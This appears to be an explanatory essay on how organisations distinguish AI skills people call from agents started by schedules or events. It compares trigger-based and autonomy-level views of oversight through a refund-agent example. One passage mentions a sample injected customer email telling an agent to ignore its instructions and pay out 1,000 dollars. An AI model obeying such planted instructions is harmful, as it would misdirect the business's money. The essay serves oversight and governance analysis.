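# AI skills that people call and agents that schedules or events start: where organisations draw the line and what it means for oversight

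## Skills, agents and triggers: the basic terms

Organisations use AI models in two ways. An employee can call on a model for a particular task, such as answering a complaint, and read the result when it comes back. Or someone can set the model up in advance to start work without being asked each time, for example at eight every morning or whenever an email arrives in a certain inbox. A skill is a set of instructions, and an agent is the thing that follows them. People often describe the first way of working as using a skill and the second as running an agent, but an agent that starts at eight in the morning may well follow the same skill that an employee calls by hand at noon.

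### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it use tools, such as a file search or a program that sends email. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop that starts when the model receives a prompt, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the model gives a reply that requests no tool, which is the final answer. In Anthropic's example,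 a programmer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the fix.

A run is one stretch of an agent's work, from whatever starts it to the point where it stops. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the word in the same sense, for a loop that continues until it meets an exit condition, such as a final answer, an error or a cap on the number of turns. Anthropic's developer kit sets no cap on turns or spending unless the developer adds one.

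Nobody wrote down the steps of that test-fixing run beforehand, and this is how agents differ from older office automation. A traditional automated workflow follows the same path every time until somebody changes its logic, whereas OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026) says an agent interprets context and makes "bounded decisions" along the way. So the person who sets up an agent knows the task and the tools but not the exact sequence of actions in advance, whether or not they are there to watch.

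None of this specifies what starts the loop. Willison considered adding that the user sets the goal, but left it out because one model can set a goal for another. OpenAI's workspace guide does include the start, defining an agent as having a trigger, a process that may include skills, and tools. But a person clicking "Run now" counts as a trigger in that guide, so something that never starts by itself can still be an agent.

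### What a skill is, and why it cannot start itself

In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and a growing number of other products have adopted, a skill is a folder that must contain one text file with a name, a description and instructions for a particular kind of task. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, opening the skill's other files or running its scripts as needed. An agent can therefore keep many skills available while loading little text for those it isn't using.

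A skill also can't start itself, because a folder can't track time or receive messages. Something else has to start a run before a model reads even the skill's description.

However, once a run is under way, the model may load a skill that nobody named. This is the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to its documentation page *Extend Claude with skills*. A person can invoke a skill by typing its name, and the model can load it when it looks relevant. A setting reserves a skill for the person alone, and Anthropic recommends it for skills with side effects, such as putting software into production or sending a message to colleagues. Since version 2.1.196, the same setting also stops a scheduled task from running the skill. In effect, scheduling a task does not count as calling the skill in person, and organisations face the same question of whether it should count well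 beyond coding tools.

### Connectors and write actions

Most office work is done in systems outside the agent, such as the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service. A connector gives an agent access to one of these systems. Anthropic's *Connectors overview* gives searching files, reading emails and creating issues (entries in a bug or task tracker) as typical uses. For most business tasks, an agent needs both a skill that contains the procedure and a connector that provides access.

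The last of those three uses differs from the other two because it changes something outside the agent. This is called a write action, and examples include sending a message, editing a record and making a payment. Anthropic lets the owners of a company account allow reading through a connector but block writing, so that Claude can, for example, search and summarise email but not send it. OpenAI's guide to building agents makes much the same distinction between data tools, which fetch information, and action tools, which do things with it.

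According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, write-capable actions require human approval by default, though an agent's author can change that. Write actions range from labelling a support ticket to paying a stranger 900 dollars, so OpenAI's building guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write, whether anyone can reverse the result, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

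### What can start a run

A trigger is whatever starts a run. When the trigger is a person asking for the run now, for example by typing a question or a skill's name, it is a called run. Clicking a "Run now" button also starts a called run, although the person who clicks it may not have written the prompt behind it. Anthropic's desktop app offers a "Manual" option for scheduled tasks. A task with this setting has no schedule and starts only when someone clicks, so its runs are called runs too.

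Scheduled runs start at times someone has chosen in advance, whether hourly, on weekdays at nine or on a single date next month. They can start late, however. Anthropic's desktop tasks run only while the computer is awake, with one catch-up run for any runs missed while it was asleep, so a task set for 9am might run at 11pm.

Another program can also start a run. Anthropic can give a saved task its own web address, and any program with the right secret token can send a request there, with some text attached. A monitoring tool might do this when errors on a website pass a threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists internal workflows, scheduled jobs and support tools as possible callers. This kind of trigger is hard to classify because the calling program may itself be responding to an employee's click or to a schedule. Anyone who wants to know what started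 such a run has to check what prompted the calling program.

In an event-triggered run, an event starts the agent, and no user has to type anything. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an event in a connected service, such as a new file or a completed task, produces a message describing it, called the payload. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that a connector carries the payload to the agent, which then acts on its author's instructions, including any the author put in the payload.

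This works only when the other system announces its events, and many systems don't. The alternative is polling, which means checking for something new at regular intervals. Most triggers on Zapier, a service that links apps so that an event in one starts work in another, use polling. Zapier's *How Zap triggers work* explains that the software requests the latest data from an app, compares each item's ID with those it has already received, and starts the workflow if it finds a new one. It checks every 15 minutes on the free plan, every two minutes on the Professional plan and every minute on the team and enterprise plans. Most triggers on Workato, a similar service, also poll; Workato's *Polling intervals* gives every five minutes as an example.

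Suppose the free plan checks for new email at 9:00, an email arrives at 9:01, and the workflow starts at the next check, at 9:15. A timer set off that check, though to the owner it seems that the email started the workflow. In a sense it did, since the workflow would not have started without it. Polling runs on a schedule but looks like an event trigger, and when the checks are one minute apart, few people would notice the difference.

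It matters a little whether a simple program or the agent itself checks for new work. Zapier first compares IDs and starts the workflow only if there is something to do. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a cruder arrangement, in which a programmer has Claude check every five minutes for new comments on a piece of code. Over a full day, that makes 288 scheduled runs, most of which may find nothing.

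Vendors differ on how they separate schedules from events. Microsoft lists a plain recurring timer among its event triggers. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a class of "proactive" loops that start from "an event or schedule, with no human in real time." Grouping schedules with events, apart from a person's prompt, seems reasonable given how polling works. Any important boundary among triggers is more likely to lie between a person and everything else than between schedules and events.

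### One refund skill, started three ways

Suppose an online furniture shop has written a refund skill. The agent follows the skill to read a customer's request, check it against the shop's refund policy and draft a reply. It can also issue the refund if the policy allows it. The agent needs connectors to the mailbox, the order records and the payment service. Reading, checking and drafting change nothing as long as the draft stays in a folder. Sending the reply and issuing the refund, which moves money, are write actions.

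The example is realistic. OpenAI's building guide describes refund approval as work that suits an agent, because it takes judgement and has many exceptions. The guide also includes large refunds among the actions that should have human oversight until people have some confidence in the agent. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a beginners' workshop, has students build a trigger that fires when a new email reaches a monitored inbox.

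Organisations also commonly run the same skill in more than one way. TechWolf's *Scheduled tasks*, part of a course the software company wrote for its own staff, describes two ways to use a meeting-preparation skill. Employees can run it themselves five minutes before a one-off call, or wrap it in a task that runs at 8am and prepares for all of the day's meetings.

In the called version at the shop, a customer service employee reads an emailed complaint about a scratched table and calls the refund skill on it. She chooses which email to use the skill on and when. When the draft and the proposed refund appear, she is at her desk and still remembers the complaint clearly.

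Now the shop schedules the skill to run at seven every weekday morning on all the requests that have come in since the last run. Somebody chose that time, possibly months ago, but nobody chose which customers' requests the run would handle. If there are forty requests, the staff arrive at nine to find forty drafts and, if the agent has permission to pay, some refunds already made.

In the third version, every incoming email starts a separate run, with the email as the payload, so a customer who writes at three in the morning starts the agent at that hour. The customer also supplies much of what the agent reads, and some customers are dishonest. OpenAI's guide includes a sample malicious message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and pay out 1,000 dollars. The runs may also share no information. Anthropic's cloud tasks open a fresh session for each event on the code-hosting site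 GitHub. If the shop's agent works the same way, a customer who writes twice about one table gets two runs, whereas the morning run would have covered both emails. During the second run, the agent would find out about the first only by checking the records.

The skill file is identical in all three cases, and the model and connectors can be the same too. What changes between the employee's noon request and the run at three in the morning, and does that change call for a different kind of oversight?

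One way to draw the line between skills and agents is by what starts a run. When a person starts it, someone has decided that it should run at that moment, which isn't the case when a schedule or an email starts it. A second way is by how much a person takes part while the agent works, which researchers often sort into levels of autonomy. A third is by what the agent can reach and change. On this view, a refund skill that can make payments needs supervision at any time of day, while one that only drafts refunds needs little.

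The answers mostly agree for the employee at her desk and the email at three in the morning, but they differ in the cases between. If she calls the skill on all forty requests at once, allows every payment in advance and goes to lunch, the run is a called run by any definition, but nobody is watching it. The seven o'clock run, by contrast, might only ever leave drafts in a folder until she has read them.

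## The view that what starts a run draws the line

Several companies that sell agents draw the line at what starts a run, so the furniture shop's noon and 3 a.m. refunds count as different kinds of run. The case for this is that a person who asks for a run is usually still around while it happens.

### Topic triggers and event triggers

Microsoft builds the distinction into Copilot Studio, where a topic is dialogue or a task that the agent's author has prepared. Microsoft says topic triggers "require input from a user"; they start a topic when the user types something that matches the author's phrases. Event triggers respond to something outside the agent and, in Microsoft's words, let it "act autonomously". In a guide for people who build on its office-automation tools, Microsoft divides agents the same way, into "autonomous and conversational".

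In one of Microsoft's examples, a company wants to catch duplicate entries in its list of customer accounts. The agent's author picks the table to watch. When someone adds a row, the connector sends the agent a payload containing that row, in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. The author may also have added an instruction to look for the same account name elsewhere in the table. The agent receives the payload and any such instruction much as it would receive a message typed by a user.

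The agent reads the payload together with its general instructions. In the example, the instructions tell it to create a to-do task if it finds a duplicate, with enough detail for someone to investigate. It chooses which action to call, but only from those its author has defined. Microsoft advises authors to keep the chain below 15 actions or topics, because agents can struggle with longer ones. The Activity page records what triggered the agent and each step it took.

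"Autonomously" therefore means only that the agent can begin without anyone typing. Its author has already chosen the event, written the instructions and fixed the list of actions.

The testing procedure shows that little changes apart from what starts the run. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, an agent doesn't react to a new trigger by itself until its author publishes the agent. To test the trigger before then, the author makes the event happen once, for example by assigning herself a task. She picks the resulting payload from a list, sends it to the agent by hand and follows the agent's steps on a map. After publication, the same sort of payload goes to the same agent with the same instructions, but it goes automatically and the author may not be watching.

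### Reactive assistants and proactive agents

IBM draws this line between what it calls AI assistants and AI agents. In *AI agents vs. AI assistants*, Hu, Downie and Finio describe assistants as "reactive, performing tasks at your request", and agents as "proactive". They compare the two to a film star's staff. The star's assistant books dinner when asked, while the agent works day and night on the star's career, with or without prompting, and does things the star wouldn't have known to ask for.

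Salesforce, which sells customer-database software, separates conversational agents, which wait for a prompt, from proactive agents, which "act without being asked". It makes this distinction because events arrive around the clock, staff go home, and nobody acts on many of the signals a business generates. In his talk *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*, Harrison Chase, head of the agent-tools company LangChain, describes "ambient agents" that listen to a stream of events. The trigger is the first difference he lists between these and ordinary chat agents.

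*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), comes closest to isolating what starts a run. It sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each with the same calendar assistant. With "no agency", the assistant finds free times and a person books the meeting. With "prescribed agency", it asks for approval before sending the invitation. With "supervised agency", a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without checking back. With "full agency", the assistant starts without a request. When the summary of a video call shows that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, it finds a slot and books it.

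In the last two cases, the assistant books a meeting without approval. The main difference is that a person starts the supervised assistant but not the other one. AWS considers that difference enough to put the other assistant in the top scope, which has the most demanding security controls.

### Attended and unattended robots

The distinction is older than language-model agents. In robotic process automation, software "robots" follow a script to click and type in ordinary office programs. Vendors have long sold these robots in two forms, attended and unattended. UiPath's *Attended Vs Unattended Robots* describes an attended robot as a personal assistant that runs on the employee's own computer. An employee who needs more information to answer a support ticket starts the robot to fetch the relevant documents, then writes a fuller reply. She is "in full control of how and when" the robot works.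 An unattended robot usually runs on a dedicated machine, and UiPath's central control software starts it. UiPath's example is a robot that gathers figures for regular reports.

UiPath's *Attended vs. unattended*, a page for administrators, calls the choice between attended and unattended automation "the first decision to be made" when planning an automation. Microsoft priced the two separately. Its *Licensing Power Automate* (2020) lists a plan with attended automation at 40 dollars per user per month and an unattended add-on at 150 dollars per bot per month. Attended automations had to run one after another on the workstation the user was using. The split remained in 2025, when Sanfilippo's *Licensing Power Automate Unattended Flows* reported that ordinary user licences gave no right to run unattended flows, and that the cheapest licence with that right still cost 150 dollars a month.

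Price isn't much of a guide to danger. An unattended robot can work all night, which is probably reason enough to charge more for it. But governments have used the same split for oversight. The US General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) helps federal agencies decide how closely to control software that does a human worker's job. The first item in its risk assessment is whether the software is attended or unattended.

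### The argument from presence

On this view, it matters a great deal who starts a run. When the employee at the furniture shop calls the refund skill on a complaint about a scratched table, a person starts the run.

A person who calls a skill to handle a customer's refund has judged that the refund needs attention now. If she knows that the customer phoned an hour ago and accepted a replacement, she won't call the skill. Whoever set up an event trigger also made a judgement, but weeks earlier and about emails in general. AWS's calendar assistant also acts without a current judgement. If six people agreed to meet on Friday, according to a summary, the assistant can fill their calendars without anyone confirming that they still want to meet.

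The employee can also answer a question. Microsoft's *Run desktop flows* describes this as part of attended automation, where the user can step in "when a decision is required". In an event-triggered run, a question can stop the work. If a Copilot Studio agent lacks a login it needs for an action, it messages the user to ask for one and can't continue the session without it. Part of making a run autonomous is therefore removing the points at which it would ask someone for help. Microsoft tells authors who want an agent to run autonomously to set up every action beforehand with maker credentials, the login and access rights of the person who built the agent. Authors can also instruct the agent not to ask users for credentials.

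Then she sees the result. If the draft offers 900 dollars for a 90-dollar lamp, she will probably notice, because the complaint is still on her screen. An event-triggered run also leaves a record, but on an ordinary day nobody has much reason to open it.

Finally, she can stop the run if she knows it is happening and has a way to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found no documented way to stop four of them, including business platforms from HubSpot and IBM. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all the agents at once or withdraw the agent from use.

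A person who calls a skill judges that the task is needed now, can answer its questions, looks at the result and can stop. A trigger can remove all four checks each time it fires. In one of Microsoft's examples, a timer sends an agent a payload every ten minutes, so a single decision to publish leads to 144 payloads a day and about a thousand a week. An employee who gets two strange refunds in a row will probably stop calling the skill, but a timer will keep starting the agent.

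Not all of this follows from the trigger alone. When an email starts a run, by definition nobody decided that the run should happen at that moment, but whether anyone can answer, look or intervene depends on who is there. The argument also assumes that when nobody decides to start a run, usually nobody is there to oversee it. Some evidence supports this. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms on which agents often work without any human involvement once an event has started them. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, yet agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone is present, and the trigger is usually a good sign of that.

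### Listing and blocking triggers

The trigger also has a practical advantage as a test because it is a setting that an administrator can look up before the agent first runs. Whether an employee watches her runs depends on her habits, which may change when she is busy.

Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* says that every connector is open to every author by default, and that administrators control event triggers, among other features, through connectors. According to Microsoft's *Data policy example*, an administrator turns event triggers off by opening the organisation's data policy, choosing which environments (separate workspaces for building agents) it covers, and blocking the Copilot Studio connector. An author who then tries to add a trigger gets an error message and a suggestion to contact an administrator. Microsoft's stated reasons for blocking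 triggers are to prevent data leaks and unwanted usage.

Administrators have finer control in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows. Microsoft says they can block individual triggers as well as individual actions, and that the software suspends existing workflows that break a new policy. It's hard to imagine a similar control for runs that nobody happens to be watching.

The list of triggers may be less complete than it looks, though. Microsoft's guide for builders describes an agent that reviews contracts as they arrive by email. The builder can start it with an event trigger in Copilot Studio or with a Power Automate workflow that detects the email and calls the agent. An administrator who had blocked event triggers in Copilot Studio would still want to check the workflows. According to a Microsoft notice on itelio's website, a preview planned for 30 July 2026 will let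 builders manage new triggers entirely inside Copilot Studio, while existing ones built on Power Automate carry on as before. An administrator may therefore have to look in two places to list the triggers, which is still much easier than finding out who was at their desk.

### Runs that the test puts on the wrong side

The obvious problem with this view is that a person can start a run and leave. AWS's supervised calendar assistant, for example, books the meeting without needing the person again. An employee can also use one of UiPath's products to start an unattended automation by hand, which then carries on alone. UiPath concedes that this "blurs the line" between its two types of automation. Even Hu and colleagues, who call agents proactive, describe them as working independently "after an initial kickoff prompt", which comes from a person.

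Sometimes a person can't do much even if they stay to watch the run. Staufer and colleagues found that two agents that operate a web browser, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. A user who watches Comet for the whole run may have little more control than one who leaves. Of the four things that a called run was supposed to provide, she can rely on only two, her own judgement that the task was worth starting and the chance to see how it turned out.

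The test also errs in the other direction, when an event starts a run but a person is present. UiPath's attended robots can start on "specific user events", and the company gives an incoming phone call as its example. Nobody at the company receiving the call chose when it would come, but an employee is there to use what the robot finds. This makes the older robots a slightly awkward precedent for the trigger view. The vendors mainly separated work done with a person present from work done without one, and the trigger usually showed which it was.

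An author can also put a person back into an event-triggered run. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, says that ambient agents needn't be completely autonomous and describes three ways they can involve someone. An email assistant, for example, can notify its owner about a document that needs a signature, ask whether she wants to attend a conference, or draft a reply for her to approve or edit. The software saves the agent's progress so that it can pause until she answers. Chase thinks involving people makes such agents much easier to deploy, because an agent that runs fully autonomously in the background "really can't make a mistake". With a review step, an email can start a run while the owner is asleep, but nothing is sent until she has read it.

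Many scheduled runs are harmless. A summary of public news emailed to one employee each morning needs very little supervision, but it has no obvious place in AWS's matrix. The "no agency" scope covers agents that a person starts and that change nothing, while "full agency" covers agents that start themselves and have broad access to other systems.

### A cheap first filter

A defender of the trigger view can accept all of these cases and reply that the trigger was only meant to help an organisation decide where to look first, before asking other questions.

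The General Services Administration's scoring takes roughly this approach, although it considers supervision rather than triggers. Agencies score each piece of software on six factors. Being unattended adds 10 points out of a possible 250, while access to the most critical data adds 90, as does output that affects people's health or safety. In one worked example, an unattended program that collects Covid-19 figures from public state websites to fill in a map scores 35, which is "Low", the bottom rating. In another, an unattended program that recommends diagnoses and treatments in a government hospital scores 170, far above the 91 needed for a "Critical" rating. Having someone watch it would only lower the score to 160.

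The 10 points can change a program's level when its score is near a boundary. If the Covid-19 program read the agency's internal operational data instead of public websites, it would score 40 and move up to "Moderate", where the agency has to document why it needs the program and name people responsible for it. With a person in attendance, the same program would score 30 and stay at "Low". The weights reflect officials' judgement, not accident counts, but they seem about right for a factor that is easy to check and a poor guide to how bad the damage could be.

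How well a filter like this works depends on which mistakes it makes. If it flags the morning news summary, someone spends a few minutes confirming that the summary is harmless. Blocking every event trigger is a more harmful version of the same mistake, because it also stops useful work such as the duplicate check. The worse mistake is to treat a called run as safe because a person started it. The shop employee's batch of forty refunds, left to run over lunch, won't appear on any administrator's list of triggers, and it can pay out as much as runs that emails start at night.

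## The view that a person's involvement during the run draws the line

The employee who calls the refund skill on forty complaints and goes to lunch starts the run but takes no part in it after that. On a second view, her absence matters more than the fact that she started it. This view distinguishes uses of AI by how much a person takes part while the agent works, so it produces a scale rather than two categories.

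Several later frameworks have adopted the same version of that scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. An agent that must consult its user before each step has little autonomy, however capable it is, and a mediocre agent can have a lot if it does simple tasks alone.

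### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the user's remaining role. They illustrate every level with the same model, the same tools and the same request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The furniture shop's refund skill can illustrate the levels in the same way.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work, and the agent acts only when she invokes it or approves the action first. At the shop, the employee reads the complaint about the scratched table and decides what to do. She asks the agent to find the order and then to draft a reply, and she sends the reply and the money herself. The agent may suggest something she didn't ask for, such as checking the delivery date, but it can't do it until she accepts.

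A level 2 user is a collaborator. She and the agent share the planning and the work, and she can edit the agent's work or take over a task at any point. This requires a shared view of progress. For example, the agent might check twenty complaints against the refund policy while she phones a customer with an awkward case. If she notices that it has misread the policy for one complaint, she finishes that refund herself.

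At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does most of the work and asks her for expertise and preferences. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over or edit its work directly. The shop's agent would handle the complaint from start to finish and ask her along the way whether a customer of ten years deserves more than the policy's usual amount.

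At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential, and she can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. The difference from level 3 is fairly subtle. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent might ask a consultant an open question about what the report should look like, whereas it would tell an approver that the report will be a casual document with bullet points and ask her to confirm or reject that. In the shop, the agent would ask a consultant "How much should we offer?" and an approver "Pay 90 dollars?", which is much easier to answer without thinking.

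At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and switch the agent off in an emergency. When the agent hits an obstacle, it keeps trying other approaches. If it issues a refund, the customer has the money by the time the user reads about it, and switching the agent off only prevents further refunds.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, or where the agent can't affect anything outside a closed environment. Refunds don't seem to fit either exception.

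### Autonomy and agency

None of these levels specifies what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues call this "agency", meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An AI agent's agency depends a great deal on its tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has low agency but high autonomy, because it runs constantly in the background of a user's application and does large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

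The shop could have both sorts of agent. One reads every email overnight and leaves drafts in a folder, with no connector to the payment service. Another works beside the employee at noon and can pay customers, but asks for her approval each time. If the second agent worries the shop, it can require more approvals, which lowers the agent's autonomy, or disconnect the payment service, which lowers its agency. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as things that can be adjusted separately.

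*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives autonomy and agency separate five-level scales and places reversibility under agency. The shop decides whether anyone must approve a refund when it designs the work. That approval may prevent a bad refund, but it doesn't make one recoverable, because whether the shop can get the money back from a dishonest customer depends on the payment itself.

### Older scales, and how far the current ones agree

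Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially how a human operator controls their mechanical arms and sensors at different degrees of automation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues, traces the tradition of graduated levels to that report's ten-level scale.

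Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that automation comes in types as well as levels. A system can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, or doing it, each to a different degree. This distinction fits the refund skill, where an agent that only drafts has taken over nearly all the reading and checking and much of the choosing, but none of the paying. A single level for the whole run would hide these differences. The same paper points out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The shop's employee, who used to decide refunds, would now mostly check decisions that an agent has proposed.

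Later researchers have produced many more scales, and they don't line up. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, set out four scales of autonomy. Each runs from a person in charge to a system working alone, so they agree reasonably well about the extremes. The trouble is in the middle. Suppose the refund agent does everything by itself except that it waits for a yes before it pays. Going by the definitions in the survey, it would land in these places:

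| Scale | What it sorts by | Where the refund agent lands |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does by itself | Level 3 of 5, "intermediate" |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4 of 5, "expert", or level 2, "consultant", if it works only when called |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 of 5, "approver" |
| OECD | Whether a person must approve, or may only intervene | Level 2 of 4, "low" |

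An agent that waits for a person to approve a payment is near the bottom of the scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and near the top of the one by Feng and colleagues. The OECD looks at the payment, which can't happen without a person. Feng and colleagues look at the whole run, in which the person appears once, at the end. The labels add to the confusion, because "consultant" refers to the AI in the scale by Morris and colleagues and to the human in the one by Feng and colleagues.

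Even careful researchers have to guess when they translate between autonomy scales. Staufer and colleagues wanted their 2025 AI Agent Index to include only agents with at least "intermediate" autonomy. They used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of this level, level 3, as a system that does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. They then equated it with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is a collaborator, but the definition seems to fit a system whose user is an approver at least as well.

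A company that writes "level 3 and below" into its policy therefore needs to name the scale.

### How the AI Agent Index rated business agents

The Index is the main attempt to apply the five levels to products people can buy. It shows how the levels work in practice, but it isn't an independent test of them, because Feng also co-wrote the Index.

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products, which they found largely by running research queries through language models. They kept the 30 that met their criteria for agency, real-world impact and being practical to study. These were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own work. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each product, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public material and ran no experiments on how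 the agents behave. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four provided substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues gave enterprise platforms two ratings, one for designing an agent and one for running it, because people use the platforms differently at each stage. During design, the user picks the triggers, actions and guardrails herself. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this, which the researchers rated at levels 1 to 2. Once deployed, the agents often operate at levels 3 to 5. On HubSpot's platform, the user is at levels 1 to 3 during design, and an agent with automatic triggers then runs at level 5, so the same person can go from operator to observer.

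This pattern shows what customers could build more than what they do build. For platforms, the annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. They had also excluded anything below level 2, so the Index can't show how common low-autonomy agents are. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* describes a study based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews with teams running deployed agents. In that study, successful teams relied on simple workflows and a lot of human oversight. Both findings can be true if most customers build less autonomous agents than the platforms permit.

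The AI Agent Index's entries for single products also give slightly lower levels than its summary. The paper lists Microsoft's Copilot Studio among the platforms whose agents often reach levels 3 to 5, but the *Copilot Agents* entry gives the resulting agents levels 2 to 4 and notes that the more autonomous ones don't seek much feedback while they work. The *Zapier Agents* entry shows that an agent can start by itself without reaching level 5. It gives levels 3 to 4 to agents that watch for triggers and run in the background, because they come back to the user when something blocks them or is ambiguous.

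Almost every rating is a range. Claude Code spans levels 1 to 4, depending on whether the user has it only plan or lets it act without asking. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research", a longer search available in the same product, at levels 3 to 5. They worry that people who use a single chat window for everything may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential actions. A level seems to apply to a particular run with particular settings, so a purchasing department that asks for a product's level will usually get a range.

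### Who the user is when an email starts the run

All five levels describe what the user can do, so applying them requires knowing who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever "issues an initial request for the agent's services", whether human or AI. The shop's employee is obviously the user when she calls the refund skill, but it's much less obvious who the user is when an email starts the run at three in the morning.

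The customer seems an unlikely candidate for the user, even though she wrote the email that is the payload and it asks for something. If she were the user, a level 4 agent should ask her to approve her own refund and a level 5 agent should give her an off switch, and no shop would build either. She also asked the shop for her money back, which is different from asking an agent for its services, and she may not know that an agent exists.

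The builder is a better candidate. She told the agent to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox, which can be read as a standing request covering every later email. The AI Agent Index seems to take this view of Zapier's agents, since the only user role it lists for them is "Designer". The builder can also rewrite the instructions or pause the agent. But she usually isn't involved in the run itself, which may happen while she is asleep or after she has left the company.

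There may also be no user. The software that detected the email may be a polling program, which is neither a human nor an AI, and nobody requested this particular run. The levels would then not apply. Calling every such run level 5 by default would hide the difference between a Zapier agent that stops to ask and a HubSpot agent that doesn't.

The person who answers the agent's questions may be none of these people. If the approval prompts go to whoever is on the support desk, a colleague who neither built the agent nor started the run acts as the approver, even though she isn't the user under the definition.

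The problem seems to be the definition, and the levels still work without it. Feng and colleagues wanted their framework to cover agents that work for other agents. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, becoming that agent's user. This is a sensible description of the exchange, but it is awkward for oversight because it counts an AI's involvement as user involvement. Suppose the shop has a general assistant that hands complaints to the refund agent and confirms each payment. The refund agent is then at level 4 at most, even though no person has looked at anything. Anyone responsible for the shop's money would want to treat this as an unattended run.

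We can fix this view by asking which person, if any, can change the outcome before a write action takes effect, instead of looking for the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It defines six levels by the rights a system exercises "without a human at the moment of action", which doesn't depend on who made the request. In the run at three in the morning, nobody can change the outcome if the agent pays at once, but the support desk can if the payment waits until nine.

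This leaves open who is accountable for a bad payment, which may be someone who had no part in the run. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework written for ExxonMobil. At its highest level, the framework places accountability with the organisation that delegated the authority, which doesn't require identifying a user.

### Levels that cut across triggers

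Grouping the shop's runs by who can intervene does not neatly match grouping them by what started them. The scheduled 7 a.m. run can work through forty requests and hold every payment until an employee approves it, which puts her at level 4. If the run only leaves drafts that she can rewrite before sending, her control is closer to a collaborator's.

A run that a person starts can be rated higher than one that a schedule starts. Perplexity's Comet works only after a person has typed a request, yet Staufer and colleagues rate it at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the Index. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, but Comet doesn't. An organisation that looked only at triggers would worry about the seven o'clock run and not about Comet, although Comet is the greater concern judging by who can stop a mistake.

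The two ways of sorting agents overlap at the lowest level. Level 1 agents act only on invocation or approval, so an email can't start a level 1 run that pays someone without a person requesting or approving the payment. Other scales tie their lowest level more closely to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues restrict theirs to agents that respond to "explicit human invocation", and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which sorts medical agents into three levels, starts with assistants that respond to explicit queries. Agents above the lowest level can have almost any trigger.

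The levels leave out whether anybody judged that this run should happen now, which the trigger does capture, and one could count this against them. For example, an employee who approves a refund at nine may not know that the customer has already accepted a replacement.

But the case for sorting by trigger rested mostly on a person being present. The levels are based directly on whether a person can step in, while the trigger is only a sign of that. When the two conflict, as they do for Comet, it makes sense to go by whether a person can step in. The mismatch is therefore mainly a problem for using the trigger as the dividing line.

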